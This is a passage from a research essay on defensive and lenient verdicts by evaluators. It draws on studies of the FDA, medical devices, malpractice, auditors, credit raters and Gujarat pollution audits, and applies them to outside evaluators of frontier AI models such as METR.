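Carpenter and Ting model the choice as a game between a firm and a regulator. Only the firm knows whether its drug is more or less promising. The firm can run up to two tests, and both sides see the results. It can submit the drug or withdraw it, and each test and each submission costs money. If the regulator approves the drug, the firm gains the drug's quality, x, while the regulator gains x − k, where k is the regulator's higher standard. The more promising drug meets that standard after one successful test, but the less promising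 one needs two.

So the regulator may not know whether to approve a drug after one success. Approving every such drug would lead all firms with weak drugs to submit early, while rejecting them all would mean losing the good ones too. When promising drugs are too rare to justify approving every early submission, in one equilibrium the regulator rejects some at random, just often enough that a firm with a weak drug gains nothing by submitting instead of testing again. The regulator therefore approves some weak drugs and rejects some promising ones. Carpenter and Ting point out that it would make neither error if it knew what the firm knows and could run its own tests.

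The cost of testing determines how often the regulator has to reject drugs. Large, experienced firms can usually test more cheaply, so a large firm with a weak drug is fairly willing to test again, and a modest rejection rate is enough to discourage it from submitting early. The regulator therefore approves more of the early submissions from large firms, including more bad drugs. The pattern reverses after long testing, because a small firm that has paid for expensive extra tests has shown confidence in its drug. The regulator then approves small firms' drugs more readily and makes more false clearances among them. False alarms come from rejections, so they are more common among small firms early on and among large firms after long testing.

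Carpenter and Ting tested these predictions on two sets of FDA approvals, measuring a firm's size by its experience, meaning how many drugs it had previously taken into human trials. For 196 drugs approved between 1976 and 1985, they counted the lines of text a government audit used to describe serious post-approval changes to each drug's label. Among larger firms, and for drugs that had spent more than six years in development, more experience went with fewer label changes. For drugs with less than six years, more experience went with more changes, as the model predicts. But that result came from only 18 drugs, and it disappeared when they raised the cut-off to eight years.

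In the other set, of 1,071 more recent drugs, an approval was a false clearance if the drug later left the market in at least one other highly developed country. Among larger firms with long development times, an increase of one standard deviation in experience was associated with a drop of 9 percentage points in withdrawals. That drop would eliminate nearly all withdrawals in the group, so the direction of the estimate is more believable than its size. For short development times, the estimate had the predicted sign but was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The data therefore support the model's prediction about long testing, which is the less intuitive one, better than its prediction about short testing.

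Neither test covered false alarms. Researchers, like the public that assigns blame, have trouble seeing these errors because most drugs approved abroad eventually reach the American market, and a drug that every country wrongly rejected would leave no evidence of its value. The game also makes defensiveness harder to diagnose, because a regulator that keeps the same standard will still make different errors when different firms apply.

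### First devices and published guidelines

A reviewer might fear blame most when a product is the first of its kind, because there is no earlier approval to point to. Stern (2014), in *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty*, examined FDA approvals of medical devices from 1977 to 2007. The first device in a new category spent 34% (7.2 months) longer in review than the next device in the same category. Stern found that technological novelty had little to do with review times, which suggests that the delay did not come from difficulty in judging the technology itself.

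Procedure mattered much more. After the FDA published formal guidance on what an application should contain and how reviewers would evaluate it, approval times for later devices fell by about 40%. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*, a report of a talk by Stern, gives the reduction as 6.1 months, based on a comparison that covered guidance on nine devices. Stern's explanation is that before the guidance, reviewers were unsure how to assess the results of different studies and companies were unsure which data to collect.

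Fear of blame could also explain these figures. Guidance can improve the evidence that companies submit, which raises discriminating power, but it can also give reviewers a published procedure to cite if a device later fails. Both effects could shorten approval times, so approval times alone can't distinguish between them. The FDA may also write guidance after becoming familiar with a type of device, in which case reviews might have become faster anyway.

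Slow reviews also affect who applies. Stern found that financially constrained firms made up a 25% to 52% smaller share of the makers of first devices than of the makers of later ones. Carpenter and Ting's point about applicants therefore also applies in reverse, because the regulator's caution helps determine which firms it will judge.

A longer review is not necessarily excessive. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2015) used differences between American and European rules to estimate the value of testing devices before sale. They could not distinguish American policy from the policy that would maximise total benefits, and they concluded that Europe could gain from more testing. However, Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, found that after the FDA deregulated established types of device, innovation increased, more firms entered and prices of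 the related procedures fell, without a significant rise in serious injuries or deaths. The two results are compatible if the benefits of strict testing outweigh its burdens for unfamiliar devices but not for familiar ones.

### Deadlines and the pressure to approve

Since 1992 the FDA has also had a reason to avoid delay. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, drug companies pay fees that fund extra reviewers, and in return the FDA aims to decide most applications by a deadline. The deadline is now ten months for standard drugs and six for priority ones. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. According to *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), everyone can see a missed deadline and the agency may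 quickly lose resources for it, while the damage from a poor decision is uncertain and emerges slowly, if at all. Schmidt had described the opposite situation, in which officials faced hearings for bad approvals and no consequences for delay.

In 2008 Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved shortly before their deadlines had later safety problems at a rate of 14%, compared with 3% for other drugs. The FDA replied that it could not reproduce the numbers. Douglas Throckmorton, a senior FDA official, also objected that the vast majority of drugs win approval at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*.

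Carpenter then corrected the figures. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the new rates of severe warnings or withdrawals as 15% of 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5% of 226 others. Carpenter conceded the study had omitted four or five severe warnings but said the FDA's records had missed many as well. The corrected rates represent about 13 and 11 drugs, so reclassifying a few could noticeably change the gap. The count of 88 out of 314 is also hard to reconcile with Throckmorton's objection, so the two sides may have defined "near the deadline" differently.

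Drugs approved at the last moment might be the harder cases. Carpenter and colleagues (2012) found the same association over a longer period and with more measures of safety, and suggested that deadlines cut short the final discussions about labels and risks. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, cite two other studies that question how robust the original result is. They avoid part of the problem by studying informal deadlines, which no law imposes. December accounts for 15% of American approvals, nearly twice an even monthly share, and for 21% in a sample covering the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan, China and South Korea. Drugs approved just before these informal deadlines had more reported adverse effects, even after Cohen and colleagues controlled for the disease, the year and other characteristics.

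Cohen and colleagues suggest that hurried regulators lean towards approval because people count approvals immediately, while adverse effects may take years to appear. That explanation is plausible but unproven, because the researchers could not observe when regulators rejected drugs. If rejections also surge in December, haste may have made reviewers less accurate without making them more lenient. The researchers estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year, but they could not count the patients who benefited. They accept that faster approval might help overall if regulators are normally too strict.

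Faster review was not necessarily less careful, because the fees also paid for more staff. In Carpenter and Ting's data, shorter approval times were associated with fewer false clearances, although the relationship was statistically significant for only one of their two measures.

International comparisons are also evidence against the view that the FDA is unusually timid. Downing and colleagues, in a 2012 comparison of drugs approved between 2001 and 2010, found that the median first review took about ten months at the FDA and about twelve at its European and Canadian counterparts. All three agencies might still fear false clearances too much, and review times leave out the years of trials that a regulator demands before a company can apply.

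### Evaluators who advise and cannot veto

An AI evaluator is less like the FDA than like the outside experts on its advisory committees, who vote on a drug but leave the decision to the agency. The FDA goes against their advice about one time in five, according to *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019). Advisers should be less afraid of a false clearance because they share the blame for it with the decision-maker. Evidence about officials with a veto therefore cannot show which error an AI evaluator will fear more.

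Selection by applicants should matter even more in AI. A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States without applying to the FDA, whereas an AI developer that expects a bad verdict can usually avoid asking for one. Carpenter and Ting's findings about firm size are less likely to transfer, because the regulator they describe discourages weak applications by rejecting some of them. An evaluator without a veto can discourage weak applications only if a bad verdict would become public and hurt the developer.

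AI evaluators, who may get less than a week with a model, face deadline pressure similar to that on drug reviewers, because a verdict that arrives after the release can no longer influence it. The drug studies give some reason to expect that evaluators who hurry will wrongly clear more models. But unlike the FDA, an AI evaluator that runs out of time can publish what it measured without drawing a conclusion about safety.

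Stern's results on guidelines are encouraging for AI, where every new frontier model is to some extent the first of its kind. Agreed procedures might make evaluators less hesitant even if models stayed just as hard to interpret. But device regulators can check their procedures against what later happens to patients, while AI evaluators have far fewer outcomes to learn from.

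## How doctors, auditors and credit raters protect themselves

The FDA's records show some of its officials' errors, but seldom what the same officials would have decided if nobody could blame them. American military medicine provides better evidence of this, because the law lets some patients sue their doctors and bars others from doing so. Auditors and credit raters fear lawsuits too, but they must judge companies partly on estimates and private information that they cannot fully check, whereas a doctor who is unsure can often order another test.

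### Doctors with and without the threat of a lawsuit

Defensive medicine is care that departs from sound practice mainly because the doctor fears a malpractice suit. Researchers divide it into assurance behaviour, such as ordering a needless scan so that nobody can later call the doctor careless, and avoidance behaviour, a form of abstention such as turning away patients whose cases might go wrong.

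In May 2003 David Studdert and colleagues surveyed Pennsylvania doctors in six specialties that attract many lawsuits, including obstetrics, neurosurgery and emergency medicine. *Defensive Medicine Widespread Among Physicians in Specialties at High Risk of Lawsuits*, Newswise's press summary of their 2005 paper, reports that 93% of the 824 doctors who replied (65% of the sample) said they practised defensive medicine. In the previous three years, 42% had restricted their practice, for instance by giving up trauma surgery or avoiding patients who seemed likely to sue. Among those who described their latest defensive act, 43% had used imaging that the patient did not clinically need.

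These figures are percentages of doctors, so they show little about how much care is defensive. A surgeon who orders one pointless scan a year counts the same as one who orders ten a week. The doctors also answered during an insurance crisis, when they had reason to publicize what lawsuits were doing to medicine. Defensive practice correlated strongly with low confidence in their malpractice insurance, which fits the idea that fear drives it, but aggrieved doctors may also report more of it.

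*Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) measured the care patients received. Active-duty members of the US armed forces cannot sue over treatment they receive from military doctors on a base, but their dependants can, and so can retirees. Any patient in the military health system can sue over treatment at a civilian hospital.

| Patient | Treated on base | Treated at a civilian hospital |
|---|---|---|
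| Active duty | Cannot sue | Can sue |
| Dependant or retiree | Can sue | Can sue |

Frakes and Gruber compared active-duty patients' care on and off base, then subtracted the same difference for patients who could sue in both settings. This method accounts for active-duty personnel tending to be healthier and for military and civilian hospitals working differently. In one version of the analysis, covering 3.4 million hospital stays, active-duty patients received about 9% less care on base than off it, and dependants about 5% less. Frakes and Gruber attribute the remaining 4% or so to immunity from lawsuits.

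That inference fails if something else about military hospitals affects only active-duty patients, such as pressure to return them quickly to their units, or if patients choose hospitals according to how ill they are. To address the second problem, Frakes and Gruber studied hospital closures on fifteen bases, which moved patients into civilian care for reasons unrelated to their health. After a closure, treatment of active-duty patients became about 3% to 4% more intensive relative to that of other patients nearby. That increase is almost too large to be plausible, because closures moved only about 13 in every 100 active-duty patients out of military hospitals. If those patients account for the whole increase, the intensity of their care must have risen by more than a quarter. When Frakes and Gruber looked only at urgent conditions, where patients have less chance to choose a hospital, the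 estimated effect of immunity was between about 2% and 4%.

Their main estimate is that immunity reduces spending on hospital inpatients by 5%, and they call the evidence "suggestive". Diagnostic testing was 22% lower among patients who could not sue, according to NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary of the working paper. The true effect of lawsuits might be larger than these comparisons suggest, because doctors on a military base treat both patients who can sue and patients who cannot, and may keep the same habits with both. The effect might also differ outside the military, since military doctors are more likely than others to be salaried and so have less to gain from extra tests.

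Nearly all doctors in risky specialties report defensive practice, but removing the threat of a lawsuit changes total care by only about 5%. Other cost estimates are also modest. A clinical review also titled *Defensive Medicine* cites an estimate by Mello and colleagues that put the cost at 2.8% of American health spending in 2008, or $55 billion. Similarly, if most evaluators admitted in a survey to giving defensive verdicts, that would not show that most of their verdicts were defensive.

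The effect of the extra care is harder to measure. Frakes and Gruber found no sign that patients who could not sue fared worse, judging by deaths and hospital readmissions. But fewer than one patient in a hundred in their data died within a year, and a missed diagnosis in a fit 25-year-old may take longer than that to cause visible harm. The extra care may still protect the doctor. In one hospital study that the review describes, doctors whose patients cost an average of $39,379 had a 0.3% yearly risk of a malpractice claim, compared with 1.5% for doctors whose patients cost an average of $19,725.

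### What auditors write when they cannot verify

A financial auditor judges whether a company's accounts give a fair picture of its finances. In a clean opinion, the auditor states that they do. The alternatives are called modified opinions. In a qualified opinion, the auditor accepts the accounts except for a stated problem, and in an adverse opinion, the auditor rejects them. An auditor who cannot get enough evidence, perhaps because the company withheld records or a fire destroyed them, faces a scope limitation. If the gap is serious but contained, the auditor qualifies the opinion. If it could affect the accounts as a whole, the auditor issues a disclaimer, declining to give an opinion.

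An auditor gives a going-concern warning when there is substantial doubt whether the company can stay in business over roughly the next year, and can do so while accepting every figure in the accounts. Researchers often count such warnings among modified reports. Unlike a scope disclaimer, which responds to withheld or missing evidence, a going-concern warning often reflects uncertainty that even full access would not remove.

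Disclaimers of opinion are rare among listed American companies because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) generally does not accept annual accounts that carry one. A company that obstructs its auditor therefore risks being unable to file. AI developers face no comparable penalty when an evaluator abstains.

Much of what auditors check cannot be verified at the time, even with full access. A company that sells goods on credit in December records the income at once, and its managers estimate how many customers will never pay. Accountants call such entries accruals. Francis and Krishnan (1999), in *Accounting Accruals and Auditor Reporting Conservatism*, reasoned that companies with high accruals are risky clients because the estimates may be wrong and the companies are more likely to have overstated assets or to be heading for failure unnoticed. An auditor can compensate by lowering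 the threshold for issuing a modified report. They found that American companies with high accruals received modified reports more often.

The finding fits the prediction that a cautious evaluator becomes stricter as evidence worsens, but it doesn't establish that the auditors were protecting themselves. Francis and Krishnan themselves say that high accruals go with more hidden trouble, so even an auditor with no fear of lawsuits should warn more often. A simpler explanation is that companies in distress write down their inventory and equipment, which produces large negative accruals, and are also the most likely to fail. *An empirical analysis of auditor reporting and its association with abnormal accruals* traces the association to distressed companies with going-concern warnings and finds no support for conservatism. On that reading, the auditors were responding to visible distress, and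 opacity had little effect on their warnings.

Changes in the law give better evidence about the effects of blame. In 1995 Congress made it harder for investors to bring securities lawsuits, including those against auditors. *Going-Concern Opinions in the "New" Legal Environment* (Geiger and Raghunandan, 2002) found that, among financially stressed companies that went bankrupt, auditors were less likely to have warned beforehand after the change. The energy company Enron collapsed at the end of 2001, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, soon followed. *Recent Changes in the Association between Bankruptcies and Prior Audit Opinions* (Geiger, Raghunandan and Rama, 2005) found that auditors then became more likely to warn before a bankruptcy.

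Missed failures therefore rose when auditors had less to fear and fell when they had more. But both studies began with companies that failed, so they don't show how many sound companies received a warning. Missed failures would fall whether auditors got better at spotting trouble or just warned all companies more often. False warnings are hard to count in any case, because a warning can change the outcome. It may lead lenders to abandon a company that would have survived, or frighten managers into saving one that would have failed.

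Fear of blame can also outweigh an auditor's wish to keep a valuable client. In a letter to the SEC, Francis (2000) reported that auditors were "tougher" on the larger clients of each local office, which were more likely than smaller ones to receive going-concern reports. Larger clients pay more in fees, but their collapse also angers more investors.

### Why raters disagree most about banks

Credit rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) grade the risk that a borrower will not repay its bonds. Grades below BBB− are "speculative". A false clearance is a high grade for a borrower that defaults, and a false alarm is a low grade for a sound one. The borrower usually pays for the rating and gives the agency information the public does not have.

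Moody's and S&P often grade the same bond, and Morgan (2000), in *Rating Banks*, used their disagreements to measure opacity. The paper, which appeared in the *American Economic Review* in 2002, includes a simple model of how a rater's caution interacts with poor evidence. A rater has an imprecise estimate of a bond's chance of default and must grade it A or B. The rater gives an A when the estimate is below a cut-off, and sets the cut-off to minimise

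cost of overrating × P(default | A) + cost of underrating × P(no default | B)

Raters face complaints from investors when A-rated bonds default and from borrowers who get B grades they did not deserve. As in the threshold model, a rater who minds overrating more than underrating becomes stricter as the evidence gets poorer. Morgan therefore predicts that when two raters differ in caution, opacity will make them disagree more often, and the more cautious one will give the lower grade in a larger share of the disagreements.

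Morgan examined the first ratings of 7,862 American bonds issued between 1983 and 1993. The agencies disagreed about 62.9% of bank bonds and 50.0% of the others. Adjusting for each bond's riskiness, maturity and size widened the gap to about 18 percentage points. Only insurers' bonds had a higher rate of disagreement, at 81.3%. Moody's gave the lower grade in about 68% of the disagreements over bank bonds and 83% of those over insurers' bonds, compared with about half of those over non-bank bonds as a whole.

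Morgan then used the banks' balance sheets to look for the source of the difficulty in 532 of the bank bonds. Raters disagreed more about banks with a larger share of their assets in loans, whose quality outsiders find hard to judge, or in trading assets, which traders can replace within minutes. They disagreed less about banks with more of their assets in buildings. Loans and trading assets caused disagreement only about banks with relatively little capital to absorb losses, so what raters could not see seems to have mattered most where a mistake would do the most harm. Gu (2011) later found the same pattern in bonds issued from 1991 to 2010, with raters disagreeing more about banks than about other issuers.

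There is good evidence that opacity increases disagreement, but weaker evidence that it makes the cautious rater stricter, and Morgan's own figures contain a counterexample. The agencies agreed most about finance companies and real estate, whose bonds often had specific assets behind them, yet Moody's gave the lower grade in about 69% of the few disagreements there, as lopsided a split as for banks. The average gap between the two agencies' grades fits the prediction better, at 0.4 of a grade for banks, 0.9 for insurers and 0.1 for finance and real estate. But the model requires Moody's to be the more cautious agency everywhere, and it was slightly the more lenient one among manufacturers.

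Until 1986, Moody's and S&P disagreed about banks no more than about other companies. Their disagreement then rose sharply, just as regulators stopped promising to rescue the holding companies that owned the largest banks. The raters may have begun to worry about what was inside the banks because investors could now lose money, or they may have disagreed about whether the government would really let those companies fail. Morgan never compared the grades with later defaults, so his data can't show whether Moody's was too strict with banks or S&P too generous.

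### Ratings without the borrower's cooperation

Agencies also rate some borrowers that have neither requested nor paid for a rating. These unsolicited ratings tend to be lower than solicited ones. Agencies may be rating these borrowers cautiously because they have less information about them, but the gap has several other possible explanations.

Strong borrowers may be more willing to pay for a rating and disclose their finances, which leaves weaker ones in the unsolicited group. In Fulghieri's (2013) model, an agency issues unfavourable unsolicited ratings partly to punish borrowers who refuse to pay, which lets it charge others more, and partly to show investors that it resists inflating ratings. In equilibrium, unsolicited ratings are lower because every borrower with a favourable rating buys it, but they are still accurate.

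Bannier, Behr and Güttler (2010), in *Rating opaque borrowers*, used defaults by borrowers outside the United States from 1996 to 2006 to test two explanations for lower unsolicited ratings. If the cause is self-selection, with weaker borrowers choosing not to request ratings, a given grade should carry the same risk of default whether or not the borrower asked for it. If the agency is too cautious, borrowers with unsolicited ratings should default less often than their grades imply. The study found strong evidence of excessive caution for banks, especially the more opaque ones. Caution may also have played a part for industrial companies, but the study could not rule out self-selection for them or for insurers.

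Other studies of banks also find that unsolicited ratings are lower. Gibert (2020), in *Solicited versus unsolicited ratings*, cites work by Poon and Firth on banks that Fitch rated in 2002, in which differences in financial strength could not explain the gap. Van Roy (2013) also found lower unsolicited ratings among banks with similar observable characteristics, and saw little sign that better banks were more likely to request ratings. Van Roy attributes the gap to unsolicited ratings being based on public information.

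The default test has its own weakness, because it compares two groups of ratings with each other. If agencies inflated the grades of borrowers who paid, borrowers with unsolicited ratings would also default less often than paying borrowers with the same grade. Inflation might even grow with opacity, since people are less likely to notice an inflated grade when the bank is opaque. The agencies' motive is also uncertain, since they might give uncooperative banks low grades because they fear blame for a default or because they want those banks to pay next time.

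An uninvited evaluator of AI sometimes has as much access as an invited one, or more. METR could download the weights of the DeepSeek and Qwen models it evaluated, whereas many invited evaluators of American models never receive the weights. The bank evidence applies better to an outsider who tests a closed model through its public interface, without documents from the developer.

### Ratings after the Dodd-Frank Act

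In 2007 and 2008, many highly rated mortgage-backed securities defaulted. Congress responded in July 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act, which exposed the credit rating agencies to more lawsuits. The agencies had previously defended their ratings as opinions protected by the First Amendment, so an investor had to prove that an agency knew a rating was false or recklessly disregarded its accuracy. Under the Act, an investor need only prove that the agency knowingly or recklessly failed to conduct a reasonable investigation. The Act also made it easier for the SEC to penalise agencies.

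*Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) compares two predictions about how rating agencies behave when they have more to lose. They might investigate harder and become more accurate, because the new standard punishes careless work. Or they might protect themselves by lowering their grades. A lawsuit follows only when a highly rated borrower defaults, and nobody sues over a speculative grade for a company that stays solvent, so an agency can also avoid having its work examined by giving fewer high grades.

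Dimitrov and colleagues studied corporate bond ratings from 2006 to 2012 and found lower grades after the Act. Other things equal, the odds that a bond had a speculative grade were 1.19 times as high as before. The odds of a false warning, which they define as a speculative grade for a bond that does not default within a year, were 1.84 times as high. The two increases should be similar, because very few bonds default in any given year and so nearly all speculative grades count as false warnings. Differences between the statistical models may explain the gap, but the direction of the change is more trustworthy than its size.

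The definition is also harsh on the agencies, because a speculative grade signals higher risk and does not predict default within twelve months. An increase in false warnings therefore shows that agencies became stricter towards borrowers who turned out to be sound, but it does not by itself show that they became worse at telling sound borrowers from weak ones.

Investors' reactions are more direct evidence on that question. The average fall in a company's bond price after a downgrade shrank from 1.02% before the Act to 0.65% after it, and the fall in its share price shrank from 2.46% to 1.25%. Dimitrov and colleagues conclude that investors had learned to discount downgrades that agencies might be issuing to protect themselves. If agencies had only started investigating more thoroughly, downgrades should have moved prices more than before.

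The period also included a financial crisis and a recovery, but Dimitrov and colleagues controlled for economic growth, market returns and companies' own returns, and found no sign that borrowers had become weaker. Becker and Milbourn had earlier shown that competition from Fitch reduced the quality of Moody's and S&P's ratings, apparently because a good reputation was worth less when rivals shared the profits. Moody's and S&P should therefore protect themselves most in industries where Fitch's share is smallest. Dimitrov and colleagues found that the odds of a false warning rose more than eightfold in those industries. Ratings in industries of this kind had not changed around the 2001 recession, which makes an ordinary downturn a less likely cause.

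Another change in the law is harder to rule out as the reason downgrades moved prices less after Dodd-Frank. Since 2000, Regulation Fair Disclosure had barred American companies from giving unpublished information to selected outsiders, but it exempted rating agencies until Dodd-Frank removed the exemption. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Dodd-Frank's Revision to Reg FD Affects the Timing of Credit Rating* (2017), the agencies argued that this would hardly affect their long-standing access to private information. If they were wrong, ratings after 2010 contained less private information, and downgrades would have moved prices less even if nobody feared a lawsuit. The market's response to upgrades did not change, which counts against this explanation, because a loss of information should have weakened the response to both. This evidence is not decisive, since investors had always reacted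 less to upgrades and that response had less room to shrink.

In one market the agencies abstained. The Act made them liable as experts for ratings in the official documents for new securities, so they refused to let issuers include any. New asset-backed securities could not be sold without ratings, so sales stopped, and the SEC suspended the rule for those securities. The agencies lost little by abstaining, and the SEC gave way because issuers depended on their ratings.

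The agencies' caution also hurt borrowers. *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk* (Arthur and Rabarison, 2021) found that companies with low ratings borrowed and invested significantly less after the Act than similar unrated companies. A further downgrade would have been expensive for them, and the Act had made one more likely regardless of their financial health.

### Strictness, accuracy and the part that opacity plays

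Greater blame does not always make ratings less accurate. Dimitrov and colleagues cite two studies of the period after Enron's collapse, when the rating agencies faced angry investors and a new law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Alp (2013) found that ratings became stricter in 2002, and Cheng and Neamtiu (2009) found that they also became more accurate, with more timely downgrades. It is unclear why the agencies improved in 2002 but apparently not in 2010. They may have had easy improvements to make the first time, such as reacting sooner to information they already held.

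Access to private information also seems to improve ratings. Jorion, Liu and Shi (2005) found that both upgrades and downgrades became more informative after 2000, when a new disclosure rule stopped companies from sharing private information with most outsiders but still let them share it with rating agencies. A stricter threshold would not explain why upgrades became more informative.

Of all this research, Bannier and colleagues' work on banks comes nearest to showing that opacity itself makes verdicts defensive. It compares verdicts with later outcomes and finds more caution about more opaque banks. Morgan finds the same pattern of caution but does not compare verdicts with outcomes. Credit grades also suit the question better than audit warnings do. A grade is meant to represent a level of risk, so an honest rater with poor evidence should set some grades too high and others too low.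 An auditor who warns more often about an opaque company, however, may just be weighing false alarms against missed failures as investors would wish.

Bannier and colleagues could not observe fear of blame, so they inferred caution from the pattern of defaults. Frakes and Gruber, and Dimitrov and colleagues, studied changes in liability but did not test whether the effects were larger in opaque cases. The missing study would test whether a rise in liability lowers the ratings of opaque banks more than those of transparent utilities, and whether the opaque banks then default less often than their new ratings imply.

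## When dependence on the developer makes evaluators lenient

Lawsuits and congressional hearings make evaluators afraid of clearing something dangerous. An evaluator that relies on the company it judges also has reason to fear giving a harsh verdict, because it could lose the next contract, the next round of access or the company's goodwill. If it has more to fear from a false alarm than from a false clearance, its own interests favour leniency.

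Under the clearance rule, an evaluator that loses twice as much from a false alarm as from a false clearance will clear any system it thinks less than 67% likely to be unsafe. Even this may understate the problem, because the rule charges the evaluator only for mistaken warnings, and a company may resent a correct warning just as much. Suppose that any unfavourable verdict costs the evaluator D, right or wrong. A false clearance costs it B, but only if someone discovers the error, which happens with probability q. Clearing the system is then cheaper for the evaluator when

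P(unsafe) × q × B < D

If D is 2 and B is 10, the evaluator clears systems with up to a 25% chance of being unsafe when q is 0.8, and up to an 80% chance when q is 0.25. If q falls below 0.2, it clears every system, including those it knows to be unsafe.

Opacity lowers q. When readers cannot see the evidence, they cannot show that a favourable verdict went beyond it. When a model is hard to interpret, the evaluator can claim after an accident that no available test would have found the fault. In the threshold model, an evaluator leaning towards clearance (K above 1) already clears more systems as its evidence gets worse, and opacity also makes that leniency safer for the evaluator. But a catastrophe that everyone traced to one model would still embarrass the evaluator that cleared it.

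### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best test of this mechanism comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the High Court introduced compulsory environmental audits in 1996. Plants with high pollution potential must hire and pay an outside auditor every year. Auditors from private firms visit the plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measure its pollution, and report to the plant and the state regulator. The regulator can fine or close a plant whose report shows a violation.

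The scheme had formal safeguards. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) learned from auditors and plants that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300). That was less than the cost of taking the readings, so auditors were probably making some of them up. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it reviewed most of them only as a formality.

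Together with the regulator, Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. Half the plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other half, which they picked at random, they changed four things:

- Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had assigned to it at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee that covered proper measurements and a modest profit.
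- An independent technical agency made unannounced return visits, called back-checks, to measure the same pollutants in the same places. Each reading had a 20% chance of a back-check.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay also depended on accuracy, as measured by the back-checks.

Towards the end of the second year, the same agencies also back-checked a random sample of the plants that had chosen their own auditors. In 29% of those plants' audits, the auditors falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings fell just below it. For particulate matter, an air pollutant, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, but 59% did, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues.

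The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Plants under it also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other plants, according to a survey about six months after the last audit visit. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the most from an honest report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for large violations.

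Some auditors worked at both groups of plants at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants that had not hired them. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Lack of skill probably does not explain the false reports either, since the same firms could measure accurately when they had reason to.

The researchers introduced the four changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most, though Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. This matters for AI evaluation because reforms there tend to copy one part of the package. An evaluator funded by donations, much like an auditor paid from a central pool, has no fee to lose, but the developer can still choose a different evaluator next time, and nobody back-checks the evaluator's work.

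Back-checks would also be harder to arrange for AI. A second team with the right instruments can show that a chimney emits more than the first team reported. A second team could repeat an evaluation of an unreleased model only if the developer gave it the same access, and it might still disagree about what the results mean. The Gujarat study is strong evidence that dependence can cause false clearances, but its remedy worked on emissions, which outsiders could measure.

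### Regulators who want to avoid complaints

A company can influence its evaluator without paying it. Leaver (2009), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, models public-spirited regulators who become too generous because they want to avoid criticism. A regulator must either be tough on an electricity company, for example by opening a review that could lower its prices, or be generous, for example by leaving the prices alone. The regulator should be tough if the company's costs are low and generous if they are high. The company knows its costs, but the regulator has only a signal of them, which is more accurate if the regulator is able.

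Regulators in the model care about making good decisions and about whether peers or future employers think they are competent. The company exploits the second concern by making it known that it will "squawk", or complain publicly, about any tough decision that turns out to be wrong, but stay silent about decisions that were mistakenly generous.

An illustration with invented numbers shows why this works. Suppose half of regulators are able and read costs correctly 90% of the time, while the rest do so 60% of the time. High and low costs are equally likely, and everyone begins by following their signal. After a tough decision that draws no complaint, observers put the chance that the regulator is able at 60%. After one that draws a complaint, they put it at 20%. A generous decision tells them nothing, so they stay at 50%. A less able regulator whose signal favours toughness can then expect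 a reputation of

0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 20% = 44%

if tough, and 50% if generous. For an able regulator, toughness is worth 56%, so there is no reason to hide.

However, less able regulators cannot always be generous. If they were, any tough decision would prove that the regulator who made it was able, so less able regulators would want to make tough decisions too. In Leaver's equilibrium, they sometimes follow their signal and sometimes choose generosity regardless of it. They ignore the signal more often when they care more about reputation relative to public service.

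Poor evidence makes hiding more attractive, because a regulator who ignores a weak signal gives up little public benefit. In the illustration, hiding becomes worthwhile when the regulator values a perfect reputation about 3.3 times as much as a good decision. If less able regulators were right only 55% of the time, that threshold would fall to about 1.3. The effect weakens if able regulators also become less accurate, because the difference in ability that a complaint can expose is then smaller.

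Leaver tested the model on American state commissions that regulate electricity companies. The model predicts that commissioners with longer terms should worry less about their next employer, so they should open more reviews when costs are falling, which is when companies least want one. If companies were bribing regulators, longer terms should make bribes a better investment, so there should be fewer reviews. The data were inconsistent with the bribery explanation. In a working-paper version, Leaver (2007) estimates that moving from five-year to six-year terms raised the chance of a review in a given year by about 12 percentage points when operating costs were at their lowest, and had no effect when they were at their highest. Household electricity prices were also slightly lower under longer terms. This support for the model is indirect, because term length stands in for concern about reputation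 and the data do not include threats to complain.

AI developers are well placed to complain about unfavorable evaluations because they usually know more about their models than outside evaluators do. A developer can use internal data to rebut mistaken criticism, but it has no reason to correct mistaken praise.

### The terms of METR's *Frontier Risk Report*

METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but it relies on those developers for access to their unreleased models. In the executive summary of its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, METR acknowledges that the need for strong working relationships affected both the design of the exercise and smaller judgments during it.

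METR wrote a private report for each of the four participants (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI), and each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could publish. The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR considers this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

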